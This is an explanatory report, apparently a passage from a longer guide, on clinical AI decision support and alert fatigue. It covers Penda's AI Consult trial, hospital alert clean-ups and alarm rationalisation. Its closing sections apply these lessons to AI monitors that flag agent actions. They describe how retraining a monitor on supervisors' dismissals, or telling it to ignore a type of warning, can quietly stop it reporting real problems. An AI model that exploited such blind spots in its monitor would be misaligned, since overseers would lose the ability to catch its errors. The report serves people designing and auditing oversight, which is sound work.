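An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The 2025 version ran in the background and checked the notes each time a clinician finished an important part of them, such as the diagnosis. It used the same green, yellow and red signals as the later trial. Clinicians could leave a yellow warning unopened, but a red warning appeared as a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before carrying on, though they didn't have to change anything.

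If the clinician changed something, the model checked the notes again. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check was still red in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment. The rate of visits left in red is a better measure than the number of acknowledgements, because clicking the pop-up away doesn't improve it. But a high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the warnings, didn't read them or disagreed with them.

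Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians at each clinic to see the tool's output. For the others, the tool ran silently and logged what it would have shown, a comparison the later trial lacked. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

Silent logging had a serious drawback. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the tool logged several red warnings that the clinician could not see. The warnings called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and the reviewers judged the death potentially preventable.

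### What Penda changed

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found the tool was often too slow to be useful because it was handling so many requests at once. Engineers rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. Penda also adjusted the instructions that determined what counted as red, so the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer.

In March, Penda began coaching. Each clinic had a "peer champion", a high-performing colleague who showed others how to use the tool. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rate and which tenth of clinicians they fell into, and many were surprised by how they compared.

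Penda had earlier changed when the model checked the notes. It first considered waiting until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda made this change during testing, before the rollout, so it probably doesn't explain why the rate fell afterwards.

The study can't separate the effects of the other changes, because the same clinicians experienced all of them within a few weeks, while also getting used to the tool. Some of the improvement may have come from repairs to the red warnings, which did not always appear in the first weeks. Penda could have tested coaching separately by starting it a month earlier at some clinics, and tested the comparison with colleagues by sending it to a random half of clinicians.

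The changes also didn't work for everyone. For the clinician at the 10th percentile, who left fewer visits in red than 90% of colleagues, the rate fell from 20% to zero. Clinicians in the middle improved too, but the rate at the 90th percentile, among the least responsive clinicians, rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been disengaged. A manager should check for other explanations before sending them another ranking, because a slow computer, a habit of writing notes late or a reasoned disagreement with the AI would also produce a high rate.

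### Errors before and after coaching

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the tool's output. Clinicians who could see the output had a lower error rate, and the table shows the size of the difference.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% lower | 31.8% lower |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% lower | 10.3% lower |
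| Diagnosis | 6.4% lower | 16.0% lower |
| Treatment | 4.3% lower | 12.7% lower |

The reduction in treatment errors tripled from the first period to the second, when there was one fewer error in about every 14 visits. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap (from 3.0% higher to 11.1% lower in the first period, and from 6.8% to 18.3% lower in the second). By a rough calculation from these intervals, the difference between the periods falls just short of statistical significance. The benefit for choosing tests did not grow.

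Acting on the warnings also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians who saw the tool's output and 13.0 minutes for the others. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians saw the output said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which added no incentives for uptake, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

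Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings and avoid some mistakes before the tool could point them out. The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the output, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Some of the drop may have come from better note-taking rather than better care, because a missing vital sign was enough to cause a red warning.

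### The risk of rewarding obedience

A target for the left-in-red rate makes sense only if visits left in red contain more mistakes than other visits. Korom and colleagues tested this by comparing the colour of each visit's last check with the physicians' ratings.

| Share of visits with an error | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
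| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours matched the ratings for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Penda therefore had good reason to coach clinicians on the first three, but pressing them to clear red warnings about tests might have changed which tests patients had without reducing errors.

Even for treatment, physicians found no significant error in about 32% of the visits left in red, so some clinicians were probably right not to act on the warning. One clinician complained that the AI still gave a red warning for injections after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. Prescribing tablets could have lowered that clinician's rate of visits left in red, but the patient couldn't have kept them down.

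Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 red warnings, of which 92 are sound and eight are bad. The first acts on all 100 and has a left-in-red rate of zero. The second acts on 84 of the sound warnings and ignores the other eight along with the eight bad ones, for a rate of 16%. Both have made eight mistakes, but ranking them by this rate would place the first clinician above the second.

An audit of the earlier, click-to-use version suggests a real danger that clinicians will follow bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 (58%). They took up only 22% of its beneficial advice.

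The gap may make clinicians look more gullible than they were. The researchers re-examined the harmful advice that reviewers had rated as a major concern and found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could follow such advice by carrying on as planned, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing course. Follow-up found that the advice had harmed no patients. Still, simply coaching these clinicians to trust the AI more could have increased both percentages.

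An organisation that sets a target like Penda's should therefore audit cleared warnings as well as those left in red. The auditors should rate each response without knowing the clinician's score, and check that the patient's care changed and not just the wording of the notes. A clinician who rightly overrules the AI should get credit for it, and coaches can make the same point with their examples. Penda's training sessions featured clinicians who had improved a patient's care by acting on a red warning, and could also have included cases where overruling the warning improved care.

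### Removing bad warnings in hospitals

Coaching can't fix a warning that deserves to be ignored, and a few such warnings can cause much of the trouble. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of the roughly 1,500 types of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, caused nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. A misfiring reminder about newly admitted patients' home medicines alone accounted for almost 300,000 overrides.

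The hospital could not switch off all the worst alerts, because four of the eight that had been causing trouble throughout the period existed mainly to meet regulatory requirements. Another alert got worse even though nobody had changed it and the reviewers found no fault in the software. It warned staff when a patient with an infection lacked the right isolation precautions, and overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. An organisation that reviews warnings only when it changes them will miss problems like this.

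Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes a larger clean-up. In 2020, doctors, nurses and pharmacists volunteered to review 84 alerts, about a fifth of the hospital's rule-based alerts. They followed a ten-step process that began with each alert's medical purpose and how often staff disregarded it. The hospital turned off 10 alerts, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged, which reduced weekly interruptions by 71,227, or 15%.

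A study cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that 53,106 alerts took up about 71 hours of staff time, or nearly five seconds each. At that rate, Vanderbilt's clean-up would have saved about 95 hours a week across the hospital. This saving is useful, but it doesn't show that staff responded better to the alerts that remained. Vanderbilt gave volunteers points and prizes for their overall impact, which could tempt people to remove useful alerts. Its programme sponsors and clinical committees had to approve the changes, which guards against this.

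A stronger test is whether people do the right thing more often after an alert is removed. One hospital had a pop-up about COVID precautions that appeared 8,206 times a week. Staff replaced it with less intrusive prompts, and the number fell to 1,449. The share of admitted patients with symptoms for whom staff ordered precautions rose from 23% to 61%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have helped, but the result shows that a hospital can interrupt staff less often without making care less safe.

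A team that reduces alarms should also measure safety. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) set out to halve a common type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 an hour for each baby. They adjusted the alarm limits and delayed the alarms, and they also tracked how long babies' oxygen levels stayed in the target range. Without tracking this, a unit could reach its alarm goal by letting babies go short of oxygen unnoticed.

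Reviewers should also check when a warning goes off before they revise its wording. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital that tried to improve a flu-vaccine alert after learning that many nurses thought they needed a doctor's signature to order the vaccine. The hospital randomly assigned patients to the old alert or one saying no signature was needed. After five weeks, the new wording had made a negligible difference to how often the alert appeared, so the team examined what triggered it.

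### One-by-one alarm review in industry

Refineries and chemical plants use a stricter procedure called alarm rationalisation. For each alarm, a team writes down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. The team uses this record to decide which alarms to drop, and a later team can use it to check whether the reasons for keeping the rest still hold.

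The same questions would work for AI warnings, but the reviewers first have to sort a sample of past warnings into types, such as "unrequested deletion" or "unusual payment". A plant already has a list of its alarms, while a language model can produce a new kind of warning whenever it reads a new log. Retiring a type means telling the model to stop mentioning it, and the model may apply that instruction too broadly. A company that tells its monitor to ignore deleted temporary files should test it on past cases to make sure it still reports deleted customer files.

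Giving each type of warning an owner and a date for its next review also helps. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes how NYU's hospital system used to review alerts only when problems came up. It then built a system that can send each alert's owner a link to review how often the alert goes off, and NYU's committee can see which owners have done the review. Vanderbilt reviews every alert at least once every two years. An AI monitor probably needs review much more often, and also whenever its operator changes the underlying model.

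### Telling supervisors how dismissed warnings turned out

Supervisors usually find out when they have acted on a false warning, because they look for the problem and it isn't there, but they may never hear that a warning they dismissed was true. This makes the AI look less accurate to them than it is.

Under the original wording in the worked example, 14 of the 49 warnings that supervisors dismiss each day are true. Without feedback, supervisors may assume that all 49 were false. They would then count only the 21 true warnings they acted on and conclude that 25% of the day's 85 warnings were true, when the actual figure is 41%. If a check costs $20, they would stop checking warnings about losses below about $80, although checking is worthwhile down to about $48. These extra dismissals would lower their estimate of the monitor's accuracy further.

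The company can correct this by investigating a random sample of dismissed warnings and sending the results to the people who dismissed them. Investigating ten a day at 15 minutes each would take about two and a half hours and turn up about three real problems. The sample has to be random, and supervisors should also hear when they were right, because if they hear only about their worst mistakes, they may start acting on every warning.

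Some supervisors dismiss a warning because they expect someone else to deal with it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some reasons for overriding alerts left the problem to another person, but other users often couldn't see those reasons. A doctor could record that a specialist would handle a dangerous combination of drugs, and the specialist might never know. The system should send the warning to the person named and tell the first doctor whether that person accepted it.

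### Using reasons for dismissal to correct the AI

The reasons people record for overriding a warning can reveal faults in it. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) examined what clinicians typed when they overrode alerts. The number of comments did not predict whether an alert was faulty, but strongly negative comments were associated with faulty alerts. An angry comment is therefore worth reading even if only one person has complained.

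People who dismiss a warning usually don't report that the AI was wrong. In the blood-pressure study by Samal and colleagues, doctors chose a reason that postponed the decision for 650 of 742 overrides (88%): "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Alsaidan and colleagues found that 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason and that most free-text entries were meaningless.

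A short list of reasons works better if each one leads to a different kind of repair.

| Reason for dismissing | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | Check the case, then correct how the AI detects the problem |
| True, but harmless here | Consider an exception for cases like this |
| Already dealt with | Stop the repeats or warn earlier |
| Someone else's job | Send the warning to that person |
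| Will do it later | Remind the supervisor, and don't count the warning as wrong |

Penda collected simpler feedback by letting clinicians rate each response thumbs up or thumbs down. Thumbs down made up about 13% of ratings in the first two weeks and between 4% and 7% after Penda revised the instructions. But clinicians rated only 12.5% of responses, and approval didn't guarantee action, since they still left many visits in red while most of their ratings were positive.

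Training the AI only on what supervisors do, without their reasons, would teach it their mistakes along with their good judgement. In the worked example, treating each warning they act on as right and each one they dismiss as wrong would mislabel 29 of the 85 daily warnings: the 14 true ones they dismissed and the 15 false ones they acted on.

The harm would be greatest where supervisors dismiss many warnings of the same kind. Suppose 20 of the 85 warnings concern a kind of deletion that takes an hour to check. Ten are true, but busy supervisors act on only two, both true. After training on these responses, the monitor stops sending such warnings. The share of warnings that supervisors act on rises from 42% to 52%, which looks like progress, but the company now misses the two problems a day it used to catch and has no chance of catching the other eight. Its records won't reveal the mistake,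 because they will contain no dismissals of these warnings.

Expert review makes it safer to change alerts based on how staff respond to them. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a system at Vanderbilt that looked for patterns in staff responses to alerts and proposed changes as rules that people could read. The changes that clinical experts approved would have removed 9.3% of alerts. This is a projection from past records, and staff had already found some of the same improvements. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* similarly projects that 14 refinements and the removal of four alerts would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. Hospitals should check that such reductions occur in practice.

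If a company does retrain its monitor, it should use cases that someone has investigated, including random samples of dismissed warnings and of runs that the monitor never flagged. The old version can keep running silently beside the new one for a while, and a reviewer can read some of the warnings that only the old one produces. In the example, reading two of the 20 dropped warnings each day would take two hours and uncover about five real problems in the first working week.
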